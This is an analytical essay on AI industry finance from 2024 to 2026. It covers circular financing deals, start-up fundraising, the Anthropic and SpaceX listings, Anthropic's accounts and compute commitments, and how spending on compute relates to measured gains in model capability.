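Stargate's suppliers are also involved in the best-known case of circular financing. Nvidia agreed to buy up to $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. Suppose $10 billion goes all the way round:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares. Nvidia records the shares as an asset and OpenAI records the money as capital, so neither company books any revenue.
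2. OpenAI pays Oracle $10 billion for computing. Oracle books this as revenue while it supplies the computing, and OpenAI books it as a cost.
3. Oracle pays Nvidia $10 billion for chips. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers them. Oracle counts the chips as capex and spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them.

Nvidia has its cash back, minus the cost of making the chips, and it also owns part of OpenAI. Oracle and Nvidia together have reported $20 billion in revenue, although nobody outside the three companies has paid anything. The accounting is proper, since Oracle supplied computing and Nvidia delivered chips. But the $20 billion does not show investors what the public will pay for AI.

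In reality the third step comes first, because Oracle must buy the chips before it can rent them out. It often borrows the money and waits for OpenAI's payments, so it can be left with the debt if demand falls short. For example, Oracle might borrow $40 billion for chips and expect OpenAI to pay $10 billion a year for five years. Nvidia's investment would cover the first payment and OpenAI's own sales the second. If OpenAI then found too few customers and stopped paying, Oracle would have received $20 billion and, leaving aside interest and running costs, would still owe $20 billion. It would have to cover that itself unless it could rent the chips to someone else.

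In a downturn, Nvidia keeps the $40 billion that Oracle paid for the chips. But it loses money on its OpenAI shares just as Oracle stops ordering more chips, so the investment adds to Nvidia's losses. Lenders to Oracle and to the developers of its data centres may be worse off, because they never had a share in the profits.

The BIS made circular financing one of the main warnings of its 2026 annual report. It argued that if returns disappoint, lenders and investors could pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a long slump (Fortune, 2026). Companies often disclose little about the terms of these deals, and the BIS saw a risk that borrowers had pledged the same asset to more than one lender (Quartz, 2026).

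The prices of loans and shares for AI companies are also hard to reconcile. Aldasoro and colleagues found that in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, AI-related borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, while other borrowers paid 6.1. Lenders therefore seem to regard AI companies as ordinary risks, while shareholders value them as if they will earn extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits.

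In Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia argues that only AGI would justify the sums proposed for the next decade. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern AI, thinks progress could stall and cause a financial crash, though he considers continued progress more likely. The heads of Alphabet and OpenAI have admitted to some irrationality in the market.

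The companies reply that they are building for customers who have already signed contracts. In late 2025, Amazon's cloud business reported $200 billion of contracted future sales, Google Cloud $155 billion and Microsoft $392 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). But such totals can include contracts with the same AI labs in which the cloud companies invest, which weakens this reply. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft as part of the deal in which Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in it.

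The technology analyst Benedict Evans has a better reply. He told Milmo that AI could transform advertising, search and software without ever becoming AGI, and that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year on extraction. The amounts involved also support Nvidia's defence of its investment in OpenAI, since $30 billion would cover only a tenth of the Oracle contract. The other $270 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders, so circular financing can't account for most of the boom. The larger danger is that OpenAI has promised far more than its current customers can pay for.

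### Billions for companies without a product

Three start-ups also raised billions between 2024 and 2026 with little or nothing to sell. The funding figures come from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that drew on announcements and press reports.

| Company | Money raised | Latest known valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1bn (September 2024), $2bn (April 2025), later $5bn from Nvidia | $32bn (April 2025) |
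| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn (July 2025), an undisclosed sum from Nvidia (March 2026) | $12bn (July 2025) |
| Reflection AI | $0.13bn, $2bn (October 2025), about $2.5bn (spring 2026, not confirmed) | $25bn before the latest round |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company plans to sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Its first funding round was about 43 times as large as DeepMind's 2012 round. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, and two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI.

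These companies had hardly any revenue, so investors were betting on a few well-known researchers and a very large eventual prize. That fits the idea of a race better than the cloud companies' spending does, but it also fits ordinary venture capital. An investor who expects one company in 20 to return 100 times the money invested in it can afford to lose everything on the other 19. Large early investments continued in 2026, with seed rounds of over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver of DeepMind, and AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta.

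Nvidia invested in all three companies in the table, so some of its money is likely to return as chip sales here too. Reflection AI began renting Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX in July 2026 for $150 million a month, or about $6.3 billion up to 2029, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*. That article is openly enthusiastic about SpaceX and takes the sum from another news site. If the sum is right, the contract costs more than the roughly $4.6 billion Reflection AI has raised in total, so the company must find customers or new investors before the contract ends.

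### Meta buys researchers

Meta tried to catch up in 2025 by hiring. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also recruited Daniel Gross, the co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, after reportedly trying to buy that company.

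Milmo reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to top engineers at OpenAI. The figure came from Sam Altman, who was trying to keep those engineers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers that large. Press reports put one young researcher's package at about $250 million over four years.

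These salaries are extraordinary but small beside the cost of hardware. Fifty people at $100 million each would cost $5 billion, or 7% of Meta's capex in 2025. If a researcher finds a way to get 1% more out of $72 billion of data centres and chips, the improvement is worth about $720 million. A company that has already committed to the hardware may therefore find that even a very expensive researcher is worth the salary.

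Meta's hiring is some of the clearest evidence of rivalry in these two years, because OpenAI loses any researcher who leaves it for Meta. Meta's new data centre in Louisiana takes nothing from OpenAI unless chips or power are scarce. Demand is also a less convincing explanation for Meta's spending than for Amazon's or Microsoft's. Fitzgerald pointed out that Meta had no cloud customers to help pay for its computers, and he doubted that better advertising could justify hundreds of billions of dollars.

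### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much of this growth in June 2024. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026, and thought it could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. He gave no figure for 2025, but a constant growth rate from 2024 to 2026 would imply about $270 billion.

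The table compares his forecast with the capex of the four companies, using 61% and 75% as low and high guesses for the AI share. The 2026 figure is the companies' guidance, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. The 2027 figure is his guess.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Capex of the four companies | AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150bn | $251bn | $153bn to $188bn |
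| 2025 | about $270bn | $416bn | $254bn to $312bn |
| 2026 | $500bn | $720bn to $740bn (planned) | about $440bn to $555bn |
| 2027 | over $1,000bn | about $1,000bn (a guess) | $610bn to $750bn |

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2025 was very accurate, and his forecast for 2026 looks about right. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September 2026, and repeating their third-quarter spending of $210 billion would bring them to the lower end of their plans for the year. If anything, his numbers were slightly low, because he was forecasting total investment, and the table leaves out Oracle, xAI and all Chinese companies. With Oracle included, capex in 2025 was close to half a trillion dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

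His forecast for 2027 is harder to judge because the answer will depend on what counts as AI spending. Under a broad enough definition, it has already come true. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts American spending on software, computers and data centres above $1 trillion a year, but a lot of that software would have sold without an AI boom.

He was less accurate about revenue, which he expected to pay for the investment. He thought one large technology company might be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion, about a third short. Investment kept to his schedule but revenue grew more slowly than he expected, so companies and their lenders were paying for demand they had not yet seen.

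## Record share sales and investors' doubts, 2026

Until 2026, the largest stock-market listing was the oil company Saudi Aramco's, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed xAI, each raised more than three times as much by listing. In a single private round, investors promised OpenAI more than either listing raised, but by November OpenAI had to settle for a smaller share sale than it wanted.

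### The year's share sales

OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By March the total was $122 billion and the valuation $852 billion. The two announcements almost certainly describe one round, since $730 billion plus $122 billion is $852 billion, so adding them together would count $110 billion twice.

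xAI raised $20 billion early in the year, including $3 billion from the Saudi AI company Humain. It then merged with SpaceX, so investors in that round expected to end up with SpaceX shares.

In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money, or $965 billion after it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared the $900 billion with OpenAI's $730 billion and concluded that Anthropic had overtaken its rival. This is the right comparison because both figures exclude the new money.

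SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion at first, and a total of $86 billion after its underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, used their option to buy more, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. Investors were buying a stake in rockets and satellite internet as well as xAI, so the share price is weak evidence of how they valued the AI business.

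OpenAI sought at least $30 billion from investors in the autumn, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and had received the first $11 billion by 6 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts the round at $15 billion and the valuation at $1.25 trillion. That valuation was only 11% below what OpenAI had wanted and 47% above March's, but the round raised half the minimum it had first sought. A small sale at a high price is weaker evidence of confidence than a large one, because the company needs to find fewer optimistic investors. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, which investors now expect in 2027.

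Anthropic marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and priced them at $83 after receiving orders for nearly seven times the number on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them. Trading began on 19 November. The first reports put the public offering at $81.3 billion and a private sale alongside it at $26 billion. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion.

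Of that money, Anthropic (2026) received $91.6 billion, and its seven founders received almost $2 billion, or about $280 million each, for shares they sold. Including the private sale, the company took in $117.6 billion.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of them make chips or rent out computing power, so some of their $26 billion will probably come back to them as sales. Nvidia alone planned to buy $10 billion of shares.

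These companies received nonvoting shares. Even the voting shares give holders little control, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Shareholders who want Anthropic to build faster or to spend less can sell their shares but can't easily force a change.

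### Two valuations from one share price

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day of trading at $97.17. The National gives two valuations at that closing price, $1.27 trillion and $1.75 trillion, which imply about 13.1 billion and 18.0 billion shares respectively.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that already exist | 13.1bn | $1.08tn | $1.27tn |
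| Fully diluted | 18.0bn | $1.50tn | $1.75tn |

The fully diluted count adds about 4.9 billion shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those promised to employees. Including them raises the valuation by almost half a trillion dollars at the same share price.

Counting promised shares also changes how fast the company seems to have grown. Valuations in private rounds usually include all of them, so May's $965 billion should be compared with $1.50 trillion, a rise of 55% in six months. Comparing it with $1.08 trillion would give a rise of only 12%.

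Anthropic's fully diluted valuation rose mostly because its revenue grew, and investors became only slightly more optimistic about each dollar of sales. In May they valued the company at about 21 times its annualised second-quarter revenue, and in November at 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. That fits ordinary investment in a growing business quite well, but 22 times revenue is a very high price, which makes sense only if the growth continues for years.

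Investors bought only about 8% of the fully diluted shares in November, and nobody knows what price the other 92% would have fetched.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and two Fortune articles by Beatrice Nolan. First-quarter revenue and losses come from subtraction. The adjusted margin is profit as a percentage of revenue, excluding the cost of charitable donations and employees' pay in shares.

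| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | −13% | $14.4bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | 19% | $66.3bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | 15% | $23.3bn |
| Nine months | $33.2bn | −$1.3bn | about 12% | $104.0bn |

The net loss is about 80 times the operating loss. Nearly all of the difference is a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion on convertible notes and related instruments, which also caused most of the first-half loss. For example, a company might borrow $10 million on a note that the lender can swap for a million shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $30 million, so the company records a loss of $20 million. The company pays no cash for this loss, but the other shareholders will own a smaller part of it once the lender swaps the note. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files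 Its S-1*, suggests treating the notes as already converted, which seems the simplest way to avoid confusion. The operating loss and the $94.3 billion charge leave about $8.5 billion of the net loss unexplained.

Anthropic's small operating loss in the third quarter came mainly from a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations and $5.0 billion of spending on computing under short-term contracts. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

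The short-term computing is more informative. Financial Express reports that computing and infrastructure costs for the nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion for the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. So roughly half of Anthropic's computing that quarter came from short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than long-term ones. A company pays such prices when customers are waiting or when it doesn't want to delay training a model. Customers were waiting, because revenue rose 47% in three months.

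Other evidence also points to strong demand. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%. As The Indian Express explains, customers were spending $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, even after subtracting those who had left.

Anthropic's revenue has some weak points. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and that nearly half of revenue passed through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. It would lose some of that revenue if it enforced its terms perfectly.

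Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A company that grew 47% every quarter would still be more than four times larger after a year, so Anthropic can slow much further and remain one of the fastest-growing large companies in the world.

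### Paying for $900.9 billion of computing

Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The figure was $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of early November, and The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found only about $320 billion of that in the filing's table of obligations. Much of the rest is probably from contracts Anthropic signed after the end of September.

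Three suppliers account for nearly two fifths of the total. Anthropic has promised Google about $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, the latter over ten years. It has also promised SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering the computing in December 2026. Anthropic will then pay SpaceX, which owns a competing AI lab, about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than half of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

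The payments are spread over many years. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that $70 billion is due within 12 months, and Mint reports that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in September, including short-term investments and an unused credit line. The listing and the private sale brought this to about $264 billion, before fees.

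If Anthropic stopped growing, its $264 billion would just cover its shortfall through 2030, although part of that money would be borrowed. This assumes that revenue stays at the third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and that costs other than computing stay at about $23 billion. Computing would add about $106 billion a year, which is half of $900.9 billion divided evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Anthropic would then fall short by $61 billion a year, or about $260 billion over the whole period.

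This calculation is crude and leaves out what Anthropic may owe under arrangements without fixed sums. But it suggests that Anthropic could survive several years without growth, after which it would have hardly any money left and about $450 billion in bills still to pay. If revenue fell, it would run short of money much sooner.

So far Anthropic has used up surprisingly little of its investors' money. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is broadly consistent with its operating losses of $3.0 billion in 2024, $8.1 billion in 2025 and $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If Anthropic needed the money from the listing, it was for computing it had not yet received, not for its current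 bills.

### OpenAI's losses

Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue also grew by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent 85 cents by a similar measure.

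OpenAI lost $21 billion in the second and third quarters, more than the $12.3 billion Anthropic had lost on its operations since the start of 2024. At the third quarter's rate, the $15 billion from November would last about four months, and the $122 billion from March would last almost three years if all of it arrives. But OpenAI's losses fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, so it may not need money at this rate for long.

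OpenAI also damaged its credibility with investors in October. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, so $50 billion is plausible for a company growing this fast. Reaching about $70 billion would have required sales 75% above that quarter's average.

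Investors had become more careful about OpenAI, but those in its November round still valued it at about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic. They may expect its finances to improve quickly, or they may value its audience. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of those who use it each week.

### Hogarth's count, repeated for 2026

The next table repeats Hogarth's count for sales of new shares in 2026. It leaves out the shares that Anthropic's founders sold, because that money went to them. It assumes that all the shares in SpaceX's listing were new.

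| Money for new shares in 2026 | Amount | Promised, perhaps not all paid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private round completed in March | $122bn | $110bn |
| OpenAI, private round in November | $15bn | $4bn |
| Anthropic, private round in May | $65bn | |
| Anthropic, listing in November | $91.6bn | |
| Anthropic, private sale in November | $26.0bn | |
| Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, seed rounds | over $2bn | |
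| Stand-alone AGI companies | about $322bn | $114bn |
| xAI, private round | $20bn | |
| SpaceX, listing in June | $86bn | |
| Total with SpaceX | about $428bn | $114bn |
| Shown separately: planned capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | $720bn to $740bn | |

The stand-alone companies raised $322 billion, about 16 times Hogarth's $20 billion, or about ten times if the money that may not have arrived is excluded. The full total is 14,000 times DeepMind's $23 million in 2012, an increase of 98% a year for 14 years. Hogarth's figures implied 85% a year, so funding has grown faster since his essay than before it.

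Most of the acceleration in fundraising is recent. AGI companies raised about $20 billion in 2023, including promised money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $23 billion in 2024 and up to $77 billion in 2025. On the same basis, the 2026 figure is about $342 billion, more than four times the 2025 figure. It includes xAI's private round but not SpaceX's listing.

The table probably misses some of Anthropic's private funding. Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, and its operations added $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It would have needed about another $107 billion to reach thezvi's $131 billion, but the May round accounts for only $65 billion. The other $42 billion or so may include further share sales and the money Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in 2025. Adding the $42 billion would bring the stand-alone total to about $364 billion.

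Including all the money from SpaceX's listing almost certainly overstates the money for AI, since SpaceX can spend it on rockets. It also risks counting some money twice, because Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX. The planned capital spending overlaps with the share sales in the same way, because Anthropic also pays Amazon and Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the eight organisations Hogarth counted in 2023, raised 99% of the stand-alone total.

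AI labs now get their money from a wider range of investors. In 2023 Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied more than four fifths of it. In 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and the seven private buyers of Anthropic's shares supplied at least $106 billion, or about a third. Most of the rest came from investors who don't sell computing to AI labs, including the funds and private savers who bought shares in the listing. A government could no longer hold back the funding by regulating three cloud companies, as it might have in 2023. It could still restrict what the labs buy, because they depend on a small number of suppliers.

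Among these suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't need either company to beat the other, because they profit if both keep buying computers.

### Capex and the limits of cash

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend about 75% more on capex in 2026 than in 2025. The $580 billion of cash that their operations brought in during 2025 would not cover the $720 billion to $740 billion planned for 2026. If their operating cash grew by a fifth, to about $700 billion, they would still be $24 billion to $44 billion short. Their combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, would be negative. (Some of the capex is on finance leases, so the shortage of cash might come a little later.)

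The companies can cover such a gap from savings or by issuing bonds. The roughly $1 trillion that Fitzgerald guesses for 2027 would be harder to fund. To pay for it from operations alone, the four companies would need to generate 72% more cash than in 2025, and they would have nothing left for dividends or share buybacks. Continued growth in capex would therefore depend increasingly on lenders.

Third-quarter capex of about $210 billion amounts to $840 billion a year, already well above the 2026 plan. The forecast of $1 trillion in 2027 may turn out wrong, but reaching it would take only another 19%, much slower growth than in either of the last two years.

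### Investors have doubts

The stock market was falling when Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 4.4% in the week before. Nvidia reported earnings above expectations, but its shares still fell 2.9%, their fifth daily loss in a row. When shares fall after good results, it is usually because investors had hoped for even better ones or doubt that strong results will last. But Jensen Huang had also just left Nvidia, for reasons that had little to do with demand for chips.

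Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, even though the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both lost more than 2% that day. Investors seemed to have become more selective about AI without giving up on it.

Estimates of Anthropic's value also varied widely. Some had talked of $2 trillion a few months before the listing. During the sell-off, some on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion. PitchBook estimated $1.42 trillion, or $79 a share, well below the first day's closing price. It also expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, partly because early shareholders will then be free to sell. Their selling would push the price down even if the business did well.

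Anthropic responds to worries about its spending by saying that it already has the customers, and that it can replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. Short-term computing was costing it about $20 billion a year by the third quarter, which is a good reason to sign some long contracts but a weaker reason to sign this many. Anthropic was using computing at a rate of about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, while the contracts up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year at lower prices, so most of that capacity is for customers or models that it doesn't have yet.

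## How much capability the money has bought

Most of the computing that Anthropic has contracted for doesn't exist yet, so it can't have made any model better. AI companies also put only part of the computing they already use into new models. Some of it serves existing customers, and a lot goes into experiments that never lead to a product.

### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic doesn't publish exactly how it divides its computing, but its prospectus gives enough detail to estimate it well. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The second and third rows are the outlet's own estimates.

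| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion, which is its revenue plus its operating loss. About 35% went on computing for training, research and internal use, and 18% on computing for paying and free users. The other 47% covered staff, sales partners' fees, marketing and everything else. Computing's share was slightly larger in 2025, at $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

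Only a small part of the 35 cents pays for final training runs, which produce the released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing when they listed in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of a Chinese company's run by multiplying the chip-hours it needed by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed for most of the training.

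| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | year to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | year to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

MiniMax's estimated share depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% without it. If Anthropic resembles these companies, its final training runs take 3 to 8 cents of each dollar it spends. Most of the remaining research computing goes to trial runs, artificial training data and models that nobody outside the company ever uses.

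The size of a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to how much a company spent on the model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

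OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. If the $9 billion projection was right, OpenAI spent a little over half of that on research.

### The delay between money and models

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. If a company raised money and signed a contract on the same day at the start of December 2026, its computing capacity would arrive between December 2027 and June 2028. If experiments and training then took six months and testing took three, customers would get the new model between September 2028 and March 2029.

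A company can speed up its work by renting computing capacity that someone else has already built, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. This mostly moves existing chips from one user to another, so it adds little to total capacity.

The record share sales of late 2026 can't explain the models of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Reuters reports that its 2025 computing bill was three times that of 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024. Its spending on computing from 2023 through the first half of 2026 comes to about $19 billion. Anthropic raised six times that amount in November 2026 from its listing and private share sale.

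Money can have an effect before a company raises it. A cloud company may start building for Anthropic because it expects Anthropic to raise the money to pay. This makes it hard to match a particular funding round with a particular model, and is another reason to compare capability with spending on computing instead of with share sales.

### Steady gains from fast-growing spending

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. It estimates how hard each test is, so the score can rely on harder tests once the best models answer nearly everything on the easier ones. By Epoch's measurements, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

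Spending has grown much faster than progress on the index, which has stayed roughly constant. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $416 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, or about $29 billion for each point the index gained. They plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, which would be about $50 billion a point at the same rate of progress. These figures aren't real prices, because the four companies also build for ordinary cloud customers and much of the new equipment hasn't been used for training yet.

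Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points times the natural logarithm of the factor by which training compute grows.

| Growth in training compute | Points gained |
|---|---|
| 2× | 4.5 |
| 5× | 10.5 |
| 10× | 15 |
| 100× | 30 |

A developer that increases its compute from 1 unit to 10 gains 15 points. Going from 10 units to 100 adds another 15 points, but takes 90 more units instead of 9. If this relationship holds, fast-growing spending should produce steady progress. The older scaling laws show the same pattern.

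Whether the returns diminish depends on how capability is measured. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so progress that looks linear on one scale can look exponential on another.

Customers may also value a model far more even if it scores only slightly higher on the index. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase that the cost of an index point does not measure.

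The index can't show whether a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which raises their scores more than their usefulness. Epoch also changed how it calculates the index in November to estimate uncertainty better, so scores from before and after may not be directly comparable.

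### Compute or better methods?

Part of the gain comes from better methods. Researchers usually measure this improvement by how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has improved threefold. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed to get the same result.

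Reversing Cunningham and colleagues' formula shows that a gain of 14.5 points a year corresponds to roughly 9.3 times as much effective compute each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar figure, about tenfold a year, by multiplying the growth in hardware by the growth in efficiency. To reach 9.3, better methods must have supplied a factor of 1.9 if training compute grew fivefold, or 3.1 if it grew only threefold. The split is uncertain because developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models.

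Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a formula to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year, or 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. Compute itself grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore supplied a little over a third of the growth in effective compute.

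Ho has since come to doubt his own result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that his formula treated every developer as equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran experiments in which they trained small models with and without well-known improvements. They found that together these improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an older network design called an LSTM. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped, and both figures are far below 22,000.

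Much of the gap closes when the models get larger. In the experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage grew without any new invention, because the transformer made better use of the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the training runs of 2023 and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data, which both help more at larger scales.

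This is a strong reason to doubt that progress can be neatly divided between compute and ideas. An analyst who sees efficiency rise each year might credit new inventions when developers are mostly using one old invention on more chips. But the experiments used at least 10,000 times less compute than the models of 2023, so the exact figure of 3,360 deserves little trust. They also left out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks drove much of the progress.

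*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a statistical study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, also attributes most of the best models' performance (80% to 90%) to training compute. In its data, the top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5.

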